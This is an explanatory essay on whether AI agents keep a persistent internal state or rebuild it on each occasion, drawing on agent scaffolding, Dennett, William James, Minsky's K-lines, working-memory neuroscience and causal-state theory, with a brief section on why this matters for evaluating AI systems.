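# Does an AI agent have a persistent internal state, or is it re-formed under each new set of conditions?

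## What does it mean to say that an agent has no persistent internal state?

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions over time. Most agents in use today consist of a language model, which is a program that continues text, and software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, instructions and files. People describe these systems as they describe one another, saying that an agent "is in a state", "holds a goal" or "has changed its mind". In the technical sense, a system's state is everything about it now that, together with its future inputs, determines the probabilities of what it will do. A state is persistent if it continues to exist between the times it affects behaviour.

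One line of thought holds that agents have no persistent states of the kind these phrases suggest. On this view, the system changes continuously, and what looks like a lasting goal is activity that each new set of conditions produces again. The goal itself exists only in the model that observers use to describe the system. The view combines several claims, which different people hold for different reasons. An example makes them easier to separate.

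### An assistant on Monday and on Thursday

A small company asks an assistant to move its customer records into a new database. On Monday the assistant finds dates in two formats in the old table and decides to convert them before copying anything. The manager asks it not to delete the old table until she has checked the copy, and it agrees. Before the session ends, it writes a file of notes listing what it has done, what remains, and the instruction to leave the old table alone. Nobody sends it anything on Tuesday or Wednesday, and the model does no work for the company. On Thursday the manager writes "carry on". The software feeds the notes to the model, and the assistant copies the last records and leaves the old table in place.

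Did anything last from Monday to Thursday, apart from the file?

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. It takes the text so far, runs it through a long calculation, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again. The weights, the numbers set in training that determine how input turns into output, did stay the same on both days, unless the provider swapped the model in between. But nothing about this company's dates was stored in them, because a model does not go on learning in use once its training ends, as Lin points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

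The activations did not last. These are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input, and Thursday's input produced its own. (Servers do keep some intermediate results for earlier tokens, in what engineers call the key-value cache, but *Agent Memory* (2026) reports that this kind of reuse fails across sessions, because servers clear the cache to free space.)

The context is the text that the model can read when it produces its next token. On Thursday it held some standing instructions, the notes and the words "carry on". It did not include Monday's conversation unless the software put it back. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. So even during Monday's conversation, each reply began from text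 that the software had just sent. An optional feature now in testing lets the interface store a conversation itself, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

Engineers call that software the scaffold or the harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define this type of agent as a language model plus a harness. The scaffold determines how stored material gets back into the context. According to *Memorix* (2026), it loads files of rules in full before the agent starts. For "skills", which are stored instructions for particular jobs, it loads only the names and descriptions, and the agent fetches the rest if it judges them relevant. A file can therefore sit on the disk all Thursday and have no effect. *Memorix* followed 19 earlier histories and the 48 tasks linked to them. Some tasks needed extra rounds of memory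 access before they received the history, and others never received it. An agent's conditions are everything it gets on an occasion: instructions, conversation, retrieved notes, tools and surroundings.

Philosophers call a mental state occurrent if it is active now, such as a thought that someone is thinking. A disposition is a standing tendency to act or think in a certain way under certain conditions. An accountant in deep sleep has no occurrent thoughts about tax, but she still knows tax law. If anything in the assistant counted as a thought about the old table, it occurred on Monday while the model was producing its reply, and there was none on Wednesday. But the weights preserved the tendency to leave a table alone when the notes contain an instruction to do so, just as a glass stays fragile while it sits in a cupboard.

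Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a disposition of this sort. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model would wrap up tasks too early as its context approached the limit. Presumably the tendency was in the weights in every session, and a nearly full context brought it out. The engineers added context resets to the scaffold, which changed the conditions but left the disposition in place.

Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats a comparison from Anthropic, in which an agent's sessions are like engineers working in shifts on a software project, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. The comparison fits the notes and the vanished activations well, but it fits the weights poorly, because two engineers bring different habits to the job and the Monday and Thursday sessions ran on the same weights. One engineer who loses the day's memories every night would be a closer comparison.

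### Three claims under one phrase

Somebody who says that the assistant has no persistent internal state could mean any of the following.

- The no-fact claim: there is no fact about what state the agent is in at a given moment.
- The rebuilding claim: nothing mental stays in being between occasions. The agent produces it again when suitable conditions return, a process that goes by the name of reactivation.
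- The no-comparison claim: nobody can compare an agent with itself at a later time by comparing its states.

The Monday and Thursday case mostly suggests rebuilding, which can be true while the other two claims are false. Even if nothing mental existed on Wednesday, the activations on Monday and Thursday were definite numbers while they lasted. An engineer with access to the machine could have saved both sets and compared them. Since the weights had not changed, a given number played the same part in the calculation on both days.

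The no-fact claim can be true of a state that lasts. A recession, for example, is a pattern in months of trade, so nothing about a single second, taken alone, settles whether the economy is in one. The recession can still last from March to September, and economists can compare it with the previous one. Similarly, if an assistant never goes idle, its intention to finish a job could be a pattern spread over days of activity. There would then be no fact about what it intends in a particular millisecond. The intention would still last without being rebuilt, and an observer could compare it from one week to the next.

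The no-comparison claim would fit a more unusual system, such as an assistant that runs without a break while its weights keep changing. This assistant has a definite state at every moment, and any train of thought it may have carries over from one moment to the next. But the changing weights alter what each internal number does, so Monday's numbers can't be compared with Thursday's on a common scale. An observer would have to look at the assistant's behavior to learn whether it had changed.

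So it does not follow from a wiped session that there is nothing to compare, nor that there was no fact about Monday.

How much the rebuilding claim asserts depends heavily on what counts as mental. If dispositions count, the claim is false of the assistant, because its dispositions remained in the weights all through Wednesday. If only occurrent states count, the claim is true and hardly surprising. The contested version is about goals, beliefs and intentions, which people ordinarily expect to outlast any particular thought. According to this version, in an agent like this one they consist only of general tendencies in the weights and the activity that the conditions trigger.

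The notes file is outside the model, but it is internal to the agent if the agent includes the scaffold and stored files as well as the model. The file is part of the agent's state in the technical sense, because changing it would change what the assistant does on Thursday. People who know how these systems work agree that an agent with a notes file keeps something, but they disagree about whether it keeps a goal or only the text from which the model will produce one.

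### Fictions that are false and fictions that are useful

Calling the goal a fiction can mean that reports about it are false. For example, it is false that the assistant spent Wednesday looking forward to finishing the job, since nothing was running. "Fiction" also has a milder use, whose best-known advocate is the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) starts from the centre of gravity of a chair. It is not an atom or any other piece of the chair, it has no mass or colour, and its only physical property is its position. He calls it "a theorist's fiction", but it is also indispensable. A lamp can stay upright because its centre of gravity is low, and this explanation is just as legitimate as saying that somebody nailed the lamp to the table. In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) insists that such a fiction is an abstraction, like the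 Equator, and not an illusion.

"The assistant means to keep the old table until the manager has checked the copy" might be a respectable fiction of this kind. It sums up much about the weights, notes and scaffold in one line and lets us predict correctly what the assistant does on Thursday, but it need not name any component. Dennett adds that a centre of gravity can jump. If someone sticks chewing gum on the handle of a jug, the centre shifts at once, without passing through the points between. An agent's goals can jump too. If someone edits one line of the notes on Wednesday, the best short description of the assistant's goal changes at once, without any deliberation.

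The analogy does not support the no-fact claim, because a chair's matter gives its centre of gravity a definite position. Dennett's other model for the self, a character in a novel, does allow for questions that have no answer. Conan Doyle's text does not settle whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, and there is nothing else to consult. An author can supply an answer in a later book, but he is then inventing it rather than looking it up. Dennett thinks that human selves are partly like this, and become more determinate as they face new questions.

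The assistant's promise may resemble either the centre of gravity or the mole. Nobody mentioned backup copies on Monday. If the manager asks on Thursday whether the promise covered them, the assistant will give some answer, probably a fluent one. That answer may follow from the notes and the model's settled tendencies, so that any rerun would produce the same reply. Or it may vary between runs, in which case there was no fact on Monday for it to report. Rerunning the assistant would show which is the case. "Fiction" is therefore too coarse a description of an agent's states in general, because some of what people say about the assistant could be as well fixed as a centre of gravity while the rest is like the mole. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, argues that Dennett realises only part of the analogy's potential, and that a self can be simple in this way and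 still help explain things.

### "Stateless" and "memory" in the technical literature

Engineers' terms for persistent state can mislead, because the same words cover different claims. Van Duijn and colleagues call language models "memory-less functions". They treat the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, and observe that nothing in the function changes between calls, so the next prompt has to contain whatever the next call needs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory as a persistent state that is written during pretraining, finetuning or use and later stably influences outputs. Under that definition, weights, activations and caches are all memory, as are outside documents once they enter the process and affect the output. The two texts agree on how the model works but use "memory" differently, so the same model is memory-less in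 one and has several kinds of memory in the other.

In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) deny that language models have any "persistent working memory", but conclude a few pages later that the models "do maintain a form of internal state", which they describe as distributed, soft and probabilistic. The two claims do not contradict each other. Asperti et al. ask whether a model keeps track of its place in a proof or program while it works, and they distinguish between what the activations encode, what an outside tool such as a proof checker holds, and what the model has written out in words. In the Monday session, these would be the activations, the database and the running text of the conversation.

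The meaning of "stateless" also varies. *Memory as Asset* (2026) calls early agents such as AutoGPT stateless because their behaviour depended only on the current prompt and a limited context. *PromptPET* (2026) describes agents as "increasingly stateful" because they now store information from earlier interactions. By that standard, the assistant with its notes file is stateful, even though the model inside it is as memoryless as van Duijn and colleagues say. Lin uses the term most narrowly, calling a model stateless only in the sense that its weights stay fixed during ordinary use. He divides memory into what the weights hold, what the context holds and what the product stores elsewhere, and recommends asking where any given product keeps information and how it reuses it.

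None of these usages is relevant to the no-fact claim, because a function that forgets everything between calls can still have a definite state during each call. The term "stateless" gives some support to the rebuilding claim, but only for the model taken alone.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, and to find out in advance whether they will. They often assume that something carries over from testing to use. Suppose the company had tested the assistant on Monday by giving it twenty tempting reasons to delete the old table, and it had refused every time. On Thursday the assistant still has the weights that produced those refusals, but its context is different, and its tools and instructions may be too.

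Lin advises evaluating the deployed configuration rather than the bare model, and he cites two medical trials in support. In the first, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points above a control group on diagnostic reasoning, which was not a significant difference, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above that group. In a follow-up using the same cases, clinicians with a redesigned workflow scored 82 to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. These trials measured skill rather than conduct, so they are indirect evidence here. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early, that was a matter of conduct, and a test made only of short tasks would presumably have missed it.

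Promises are more fragile than test results. The assistant said on Monday that it would not delete the table, but this bound the Thursday session only because a line in a file recorded it. Without that line, only the model's general caution would have protected the table. The file can also change while the agent is idle. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews and curates past sessions and stored memories. A promise in the record may also never have come from the model, since Anthropic tells programmers in its developer guide that they can write the assistant's earlier messages themselves.

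The same difficulty applies to claims about what an AI "wants". If a goal persists inside the system, a researcher can hope to find it once and then monitor it. But if conditions produce the goal each time, an inspection that finds no bad goal covers only the conditions at the time, and the researcher still has to ask which other conditions would produce one.

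## Do human minds keep their states, or rebuild them?

In his chapter on the stream of thought in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James argued that no mental state, once gone, can recur and be identical with what it was before. He called a permanent idea that makes periodic appearances "as mythological an entity as the Jack of Spades". He was rejecting a tradition, going back to John Locke, that treats the mind as a compound of simple ideas, which stay the same as they enter into different combinations. On that view, the idea of green can leave consciousness, continue to exist elsewhere, and come back as the same idea.

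### James's case against the returning idea

James starts with sensations, where his opponents' case looks strongest. He argues that hearing the same note twice, as when someone strikes the same piano key again, doesn't prove that the sensation was the same. People attend to things and hardly notice the sensations that inform them about those things. A lawn looks the same green in sun and in shade, yet a painter would need dark brown for one part of it and bright yellow for another. So people's offhand reports that two of their sensations were identical are very weak evidence.

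The senses also change from hour to hour. The eye is most sensitive when light first reaches it, then quickly dulls. People feel things differently when they are hungry or tired, and differently again in old age, though they never doubt that they are sensing the same world.

James's main argument assumes that every change in the brain, however small, brings an equal change in feeling. A sensation could then recur exactly only if the brain had not changed since the first time, but everything that happens in between leaves some mark on it. Thoughts are even less likely to recur than sensations, because a person who thinks of a fact again thinks of it in new relations and from a slightly different angle.

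James's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the Jack of Spades comparison would require. It rules out only the exact return of a total state, and hardly anything in nature recurs that exactly. A goal could stay the same while the rest of the mind changed, and James himself allows that something like an earlier brain state may come back. The argument also depends on the fact that thinking changes the brain, whereas running most language models in use leaves their weights unchanged. If the assistant from the database example received exactly the same input on Monday and Thursday, it could repeat the same calculation, apart from small rounding differences.

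### How can people recognise what never comes back?

One objection to the view that minds rebuild their states is that people recall and recognise things all the time. When a man hears a tune, recognises it as the one his mother sang, and can hum the next line, the same idea seems to have returned.

Part of James's reply is that different states can mean the same thing. In his chapter on conception, he gives the example of a mechanical puzzle. Someone who has solved it has a much richer thought of it than she had at first, but she knows that both thoughts are of the same puzzle. James therefore accepts that something in the mind is unchanging. He holds that a conception, such as that of white, never turns into another, even if the white paper in front of us has been scorched black. But what stays the same is a meaning, which, like the number thirteen, does not have to be stored anywhere between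 one thought and the next.

The rest of the reply uses memory against the objection. Even if an old idea did come back unchanged, James argues, this would not be remembering, because a mere repeat has no connection with the original. A clock that strikes today is not aware that it struck yesterday. To remember an event, a person must think of it as part of her own past, which means thinking of it together with its surroundings.

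James explains memory with a simple scheme. Let *n* be a past event, *o* its setting (the date, the place, the sense of having been there) and *m* whatever in the present sets off the memory. Let *M*, *N* and *O* be the parts of the brain that are active when a person thinks of each. Experience forms paths between *M* and *N* and between *N* and *O*. The person retains the event while these paths are idle and recalls it when they become active. The path from *M* to *N* explains why the event comes to mind, and the path from *N* to *O* explains why she takes it for a memory rather than something she has just imagined.

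For James, no idea is stored unconsciously between the two occasions. Retention is a physical feature of the brain, "not a fact of the mental order". The sleeping accountant's knowledge of tax law would be a set of idle paths in the brain. James accepts that thoughts are rebuilt, but he can do so only because he believes the paths last.

He also quotes an example from the philosopher James Mill, in which a man ties a knot in his handkerchief to remember an errand. The knot contains no information about the errand and works only because the man's brain now links the two. The assistant's notes file, by contrast, states the instruction explicitly, so a model that retains nothing from Monday can follow it.

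Buddhist philosophers had gone further than James many centuries earlier. According to the doctrine of momentariness, things last only for an instant and then give rise to their successors. What people call one lasting mind is a series of moments, each helping to cause the next, much as a lamp can burn all night without any single flame lasting until morning. A person remembers because an earlier experience affects later moments in the series, which requires no enduring self. James claims less, since he says he is not denying that a state of mind has some duration. He also thinks that consciousness flows without joints, whereas the Buddhist series consists of distinct moments. Both accounts have to explain how an experience can have effects after a gap such as dreamless sleep. James appeals to paths in the brain. Some Buddhist schools spoke of "seeds" that experiences leave in the series,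 and the Yogācāra school added a store consciousness beneath ordinary awareness to hold them, though this too was a succession of moments.

### Minsky's K-lines

James leaves open whether part of a state can return while the rest differs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, developed a theory of memory that depends on this being possible. In *K-Lines* (1979), he proposed that remembering an idea means switching back on some of the parts of the mind that were active when the person had it. He later retold the theory in short essays in *The Society of Mind*.

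Minsky's mind consists of a great many simple parts. He calls them "agents", but each is far simpler than an AI agent. For convenience he treats every part as either active or quiet. The essay *Partial Mental States* then defines two kinds of state:

- A total state is a list of which parts are active and which are quiet at a given moment.
- A partial state says that certain parts are active and leaves the others unspecified.

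A mind is in exactly one total state at a time but in many partial states at once, because a partial state is an incomplete description. A toy mind with ten parts, each either active or inactive, has 1,024 possible total states (two to the tenth power). A partial state that names three active parts leaves the other seven unspecified, so it fits 128 of those total states. The mind can therefore return to the same partial state many times without repeating a total state, and James's argument about the brain does not rule this out.

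A K-line (short for "knowledge-line") brings the partial state back. It is a wirelike structure that attaches itself to whichever parts are active when someone solves a problem or has a good idea. Activating the K-line later arouses those parts and puts the person in a state much like the earlier one.

The later essay, also called *K-Lines*, illustrates this with a bicycle repair. Before starting, the mechanic smears red paint on his hands, so every tool he uses is marked red. The next time he fixes a bicycle, he takes out all the red tools at once. If he uses another colour for another kind of job, some tools will have several colours, just as one part of the mind can belong to many K-lines. Minsky admits that the scheme needs refinement, since the paint also marks a wrench that did not fit. K-lines can also conflict. Someone who tries to imagine a round square activates two K-lines that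 compete for the same shape-describing parts, and may be left with no definite shape.

Minsky proposed K-lines as a way memory could work, but offered no experiment to show that brains contain them. Still, the proposal shows that a state can be rebuilt and be the same as before. Activating a K-line brings back the old partial state, making you, in those respects, "more like an earlier version of yourself". The K-line itself lasts the whole time, though it is only a connection while idle. Minsky adds in *Momentary Mental State* that examining a present thought changes it, so nobody can verify any of this by looking inward.

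### Holding a location in mind for a second and a half

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds after the senses stop supplying it, as when someone remembers a phone number just long enough to dial it. It is a good place to test these ideas because if any mental state persists without being rebuilt, this one should.

For a long time the evidence suggested that the brain holds a short-term memory by keeping neurons firing. In the 1970s, researchers recording from monkeys found neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that kept firing while the animal waited to respond. Many were selective, with different neurons firing through the delay depending on whether the monkey had to remember a spot on the left or the right. The standard explanation is that the neurons excite one another, so the firing continues after the cue has gone. But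 each spike lasts only about a millisecond, so the pattern persists only because the neurons keep renewing it.

But the older recordings could make brief firing look steady, because researchers could record only a few neurons at a time and averaged over many trials. If a neuron fires only in the first half of the delay on some trials and only in the second half on the others, the average will show steady firing throughout the delay, even though the neuron never fired for the whole delay on any single trial.

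Mongillo and colleagues (2008) proposed how a memory could survive without continuous firing. When the neurons that code for an item fire, they temporarily strengthen the synapses, or connections, between them. This change lasts about a second, according to *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026). If something stimulates the network within that time, the item can become active again, but without reactivation the trace is lost. Researchers call this an "activity-silent" memory, and it resembles a K-line that fades within seconds.

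To detect a memory that gives off no signal, Wolff and colleagues (2017) showed people a bright picture unrelated to the task during the delay and recorded the brain's response with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The picture was always the same, so they attributed differences in the response to differences in the brain. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) recounts that this method can reveal a remembered item that researchers cannot detect in the ongoing EEG. Rose and colleagues similarly used a magnetic pulse to the relevant network. The pulse brought back the pattern of activity for an item that people were holding passively, and it influenced how well they remembered.

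The activity that returns may not be a copy of the original. An earlier experiment with the sonar method, *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (2015), compared the pattern that appeared when people first saw the item with the pattern that the neutral picture brought out later. Both carried information about the item, but there was no sign that they shared a code. In *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2020) showed people neutral pictures at different times during a delay. The brain's overall response differed from one time to the next, while the code for the remembered orientation stayed the same. This roughly fits Minsky's distinction, since the total state changed while part of it stayed stable.

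Whether an item is active also seems to depend on whether the person needs it next. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, had 50 people hold two items in mind and switch priority between them. During the delay, the item needed for the next decision was in an active state, detectable in spontaneous brain activity. According to *Premembering Experience*, items kept for later often leave no detectable trace, even though people can still use them when needed.

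Finding no trace of activity in EEG doesn't show that there was none, because EEG measures the summed signals of huge numbers of neurons through the skull and could easily miss a few that kept firing. Some researchers now prefer the term "activity-quiescent" for this reason.

Better evidence requires recordings of many single neurons at once. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) made such recordings in three monkeys for *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*. A cue appeared for 50 milliseconds at one of eight locations, and after a delay of about 1.5 seconds the monkey had to look at where the cue had been. The team recorded 8,225 units (single neurons or small clusters) over 25 sessions. They trained a classifier to infer the location from the firing at each moment, and tracked its confidence.

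Information about the location lasted through the whole delay when averaged over trials, but it came and went on single trials. "On" periods lasted an average of 192 milliseconds and "Off" periods 146. In the Off periods, the neurons fired at their resting rate, and the location of the cue explained 0.7% of the variance in firing rates, compared with 8.2% in the On periods. The monkeys still performed very well, so something must have preserved the location across the gaps.

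The team looked for the memory in the connections between neurons. They identified pairs in which one neuron tended to fire within ten milliseconds of the other. Which pairs did this depended on the location the monkey was remembering, even when the team analysed only the Off periods. The result fits the synaptic account, but the evidence is indirect because the team inferred the connections from spike timing and did not measure synapses. The neurons also kept firing at their resting rate during the Off periods, so they were not literally silent.

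Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, dispute part of this. They used similar probes in two monkeys and pooled the firing of all the neurons at a site. In one example trial, for a location to which the site responded strongly, the pooled firing was above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond slices. For a location that the site did not favour, it was above that level in only one slice, so a researcher who tested only that location would have concluded that there was no persistent activity.

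They also checked whether neurons with the same preferred location ever fell silent together, which would make the pauses in their pooled firing longer than the firing rate alone would predict. The pauses were shorter than predicted. The neurons seemed to fire at different times, so that together they covered the delay.

But when Mozumder and colleagues applied a classifier, they found On and Off periods too. In the prefrontal cortex, neurons' preference for particular locations was 77.6% weaker during Off periods. The parietal cortex, further back in the brain, partly shared these lapses. Its neurons' preference weakened by 30.3% during prefrontal Off periods, while the prefrontal neurons' preference weakened by 11.7% during parietal Off periods.

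Both teams find that the information in the firing fluctuates within a single trial, so the dispute has narrowed to how the information is kept when local firing lapses. Panichello and colleagues think that it disappears from the local firing for a while and that connections bridge the gap, while Mozumder and colleagues think that firing across the wider network carries it throughout. Mozumder and colleagues found that when one area lapsed, the preference in the other dropped only modestly. This favours their view on this point but does not rule out a contribution from synaptic changes.

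The two mechanisms may work together. Rats with too little of the protein Syt7 in the prefrontal cortex had trouble learning when they had to remember a signal across a short pause. *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* (2026) links this to the hypothesis that short-term strengthening of synapses helps groups of neurons keep firing, though it allows for other explanations. Some memories seem to involve continuous firing for much longer than a second. *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* (2026) cites cells in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, that fire throughout a delay of about 30 seconds.

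### The same task with different neurons

Over weeks, neurons can change roles. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) followed several hundred cells in the parietal cortex of mice for a month as they performed a navigation task in virtual reality. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* (2018), the relation between a cell's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed a great deal over weeks, so that different cells came to carry information about the type of trial and the mouse's place in the maze. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift. The population as a whole had statistically similar properties each day, and its information about the task was stable for over a week.

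Drift makes it hard to find a memory once and then monitor it through the same cells. A researcher who identified the cells that signalled a left turn, then checked the same cells a month later, might wrongly conclude that the mouse had forgotten the maze. It would be better to study the whole population again or watch where the mouse turns. A drifting cortex is partly like the imagined assistant whose weights keep changing, but it shows that the no-comparison claim needs a qualification. Single cells may be useless for comparing the mouse with its earlier self, but the population and the behaviour can still be used.

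This is also a problem for James and Minsky, at least if we take them literally. James's worn paths and Minsky's K-lines both assume that the parts involved keep the same jobs. Reactivating the parts that were used before would not restore the earlier state if those parts had since taken on different jobs.

It remains unclear how general drift is. *Monitoring activity in neural circuits with genetically encoded indicators* reviews two contrasting earlier findings. Cells in the mouse visual cortex kept their preferences for lines at particular angles over several weeks. Most cells in the hippocampus did not keep their preferences for particular places, although the population preserved an accurate map. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (2024) found that the activity of mouse prefrontal neurons during a learned task stayed stable over weeks.

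Some of what looks like drift could also be learning. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025) tracked 2,511 neurons in 10 mice for seven days while the animals learned where to find two rewards. The neurons' activity patterns changed as the mice's performance improved, and by the seventh day there were two distinct, stable patterns.

### What has to last for a thought to come back

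Nothing in this evidence suggests that a mind can rebuild a thought from nothing. After a lapse in firing, a monkey can look at the right spot only if the location has left some trace elsewhere, in its synapses or in the firing of other brain areas. When a mouse's cells change roles, the population is still organised to carry the same information. So a mind can rebuild its activity while something underlying that activity persists.

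James says the lasting thing is not a mental state, because an idle brain path is only a physical trace and not a thought. But the traces in these experiments are more specific than the word "disposition" may suggest. A glass's fragility, for example, contains no record of what has happened to the glass, whereas the pattern of connections that Panichello and colleagues found differed according to which location the monkey had seen a second earlier. The pulse that Rose and colleagues sent in brought back one particular item. Such a trace does much of what people expect of a memory, even while it has no effect on behaviour. Whether to call it mental is partly a matter of definition, but experiments can test whether it is specific to one episode and whether altering it would alter what comes back.

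People and the assistant differ on those questions. When the manager asked a human colleague to leave the old table alone, the request changed the colleague's brain, so she could still remember it on Thursday after going home and sleeping. The same request did not change the assistant's weights, and only the notes file preserved it until Thursday. People's thoughts also start afresh after sleep, so starting afresh on each occasion does not set an agent apart. The larger difference is that an agent's past experience does not change the weights that rebuild its state.

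## Is an agent's "current state" a fact about it or a choice of description?

A monkey in a memory experiment is in a definite physical condition at every moment, but researchers can describe that condition in many ways. One could list every molecule in its brain, another the firing of a few hundred neurons, and a third only the location the monkey remembers. An AI agent can also be described in many ways, which lends some support to the claim that there is no fact about what its current state is. If the describer decides what goes into the state, perhaps the state belongs to the description and not to the agent. The mathematical definition of a state helps here because it separates what the describer chooses from what the system determines.

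### When the rest of the past stops mattering

A summary of a system's past is a state if, for anyone who knows the summary, the rest of the past is no help in predicting the future. If *h* is the whole history up to now and *s* is the summary, then

P(future | *s*, *h*) = P(future | *s*)

A description has the Markov property if knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. A photograph of a chessboard, together with whose turn it is, nearly has this property for predicting legal moves. Someone can work out almost all of them from the photograph, but can't tell whether a player has already moved her king and so may not castle. With that fact and a few similar ones added, the position is a state for predicting which moves are legal, but not for predicting which move she will choose, since that may depend on how tired she is.

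For an agent, the summary has to work for every possible series of future inputs, since nobody can foresee which ones will come.

*The Agent Function*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent in the most general terms as a rule that takes everything it has observed and done so far and returns what to do now. No agent can apply such a rule directly, because it has only its current observation and what it has remembered. The textbook calls the remembered part the belief state and describes the agent with two functions that each take the old belief state and a new observation. The function *remember* returns the next belief state, and *do* returns a command.

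The textbook's example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. One of its rules is to buy 48 rolls when the household has fewer than 60 left and the price is more than 10% below its 20-day average. To follow this rule exactly, the program must store 20 prices, because the oldest price drops out of the average each day. A simpler program stores only a running average and moves it a twentieth of the way towards each new price. The two programs will mostly buy on the same days, but they have different states. For the exact program, it matters whether an unusually high price came 19 days ago or yesterday, because the older price is about to drop out of the average. The simpler program keeps no record of individual days. Someone who saw only the purchases might never work out which program was running, but what each program stores is still a fact about it.

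### The smallest summary that will do

The Markov property alone doesn't determine a single state, because the complete history always has it, and so does the complete history with irrelevant data added. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield look for the smallest summary that still predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

Their method groups histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could come next, and each group is called a "causal state". One can build the groups in stages, starting with histories that give the same probabilities for the next observation. Some of these will give different probabilities for the next two observations, so they go into separate groups, and the splitting continues through longer and longer futures.

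All histories of a fair coin fall into one group, because past tosses don't change the odds of the next one. A lamp that alternates between red and green has two causal states, and a lamp that cycles through four colours has four. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure a process's memory as the average information, in bits, needed to specify which state it is in. The alternating lamp has one bit of memory, the four-colour lamp has two, and the coin has zero, even though its record is the most irregular of the three.

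Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of grouping histories predicts better than the causal states, and that any grouping that predicts equally well uses at least as much memory. They also prove that any grouping that matches the causal states in both prediction and memory is the same grouping, except perhaps for histories with zero probability. A richer description that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states. So two researchers who start from the same observations and want the best predictions for the least memory will independently arrive at the same states. Physicists still use the definition. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), for example, applies it to simple models of magnets.

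The proofs assume that the probabilities are known, that the process's statistics stay the same over time, and that the predictor has no outside source of information. An AI agent may not satisfy these assumptions. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore relax the second one, allowing the statistics to change as long as a given history gives the same predictions whenever it occurs. If an agent's provider swaps the model, the agent fails even this weaker condition unless the history includes the swap.

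### A server that is up or down

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a server is up or down. The server's condition doesn't change. Before taking any readings, the agent gives each possibility a probability of 50%. Its sensor is right 80% of the time, whether the server is up or down.

The agent's belief state here is a probability for each condition of the server. If *b*(*s*) is the probability that the agent gives to condition *s*, and a new reading *o* comes in, the new probability is

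*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*) Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*) *b*(*s*)

*T*(*s′* | *s*) is the chance that the server moves from condition *s* to condition *s′* between readings. The sum, taken over every earlier condition *s*, gives the agent's prediction before it looks at the sensor. *O*(*o* | *s′*) is the chance of getting this reading if the server is now in condition *s′*. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to one. (If the agent can affect the server, by restarting it for instance, *T* also depends on what the agent did.)

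This server never changes, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities as they were. If the first reading is "up", the possibility that the server is up gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the possibility that it is down gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaling these weights to add up to one gives 80% and 20%. If the next reading is "down", both weights are 0.16, so the agent's probability that the server is up returns to 50%. A third reading of "up" raises it to 80% again.

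The histories "up" and "up, down, up" therefore lead to the same belief. After either one, the next reading has a 68% chance of being "up", and the forecasts for all later readings also match, so they are one state under the causal-state rule. The state depends only on how many more "up" readings than "down" readings a history contains. Ten readings can form 1,024 different sequences, but these lead to only 11 states.

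Now suppose the agent must also report how many readings it took. It has to report one after "up" and three after "up, down, up". The two histories now require different reports, so they are two states. Only the agent's task has changed, while the server and the sensor are the same as before.

An easier task can require fewer states. If the agent has to say right now whether the server is more likely up or down, and will then stop, it needs to distinguish only three cases: more likely up, more likely down, and even. If more readings are coming, three cases aren't enough. An agent that remembers only "more likely up" can't tell what to conclude from a reading of "down", because it doesn't know whether "up" was ahead by one reading or by five. Shalizi and Crutchfield likewise note that their theorems concern the hardest task, predicting futures of every length, and that predicting only the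 next few steps can take fewer states.

The state therefore depends on the question, but once the question is fixed, nobody can choose which histories count as the same. Suppose the server has a 10% chance of switching between one reading and the next. The history "up" still gives 80%, but "up, down, up" now gives about 75%, because older readings have become less informative. The two histories no longer count as the same, solely because the server behaves differently.

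The first feature of the example relevant to the claims about agents is that the belief of 80% went away and came back. After the second reading the agent was at 50%, and nothing in it needed to preserve the earlier belief. Under the formal definition, being in the same state means having the same future prospects, so the agent was in the same state after the third reading as after the first. The definition doesn't require anything to persist between the two. A rebuilt state can therefore be the same state, which is close to what Minsky wanted from a K-line. This also means the mathematics cannot settle whether an agent's goals persist or are rebuilt, since the result is the same in both cases.

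The other is that a belief state describes the agent's information, not the server, which was either up or down the whole time. Two agents with different readings could both apply the formula correctly and hold different beliefs about the server. There is still a fact about what each agent's readings support. Whether an agent actually holds the belief its readings support is a separate question about its internals, which researchers have begun to investigate in trained models.

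### What the observer chooses and what the system settles

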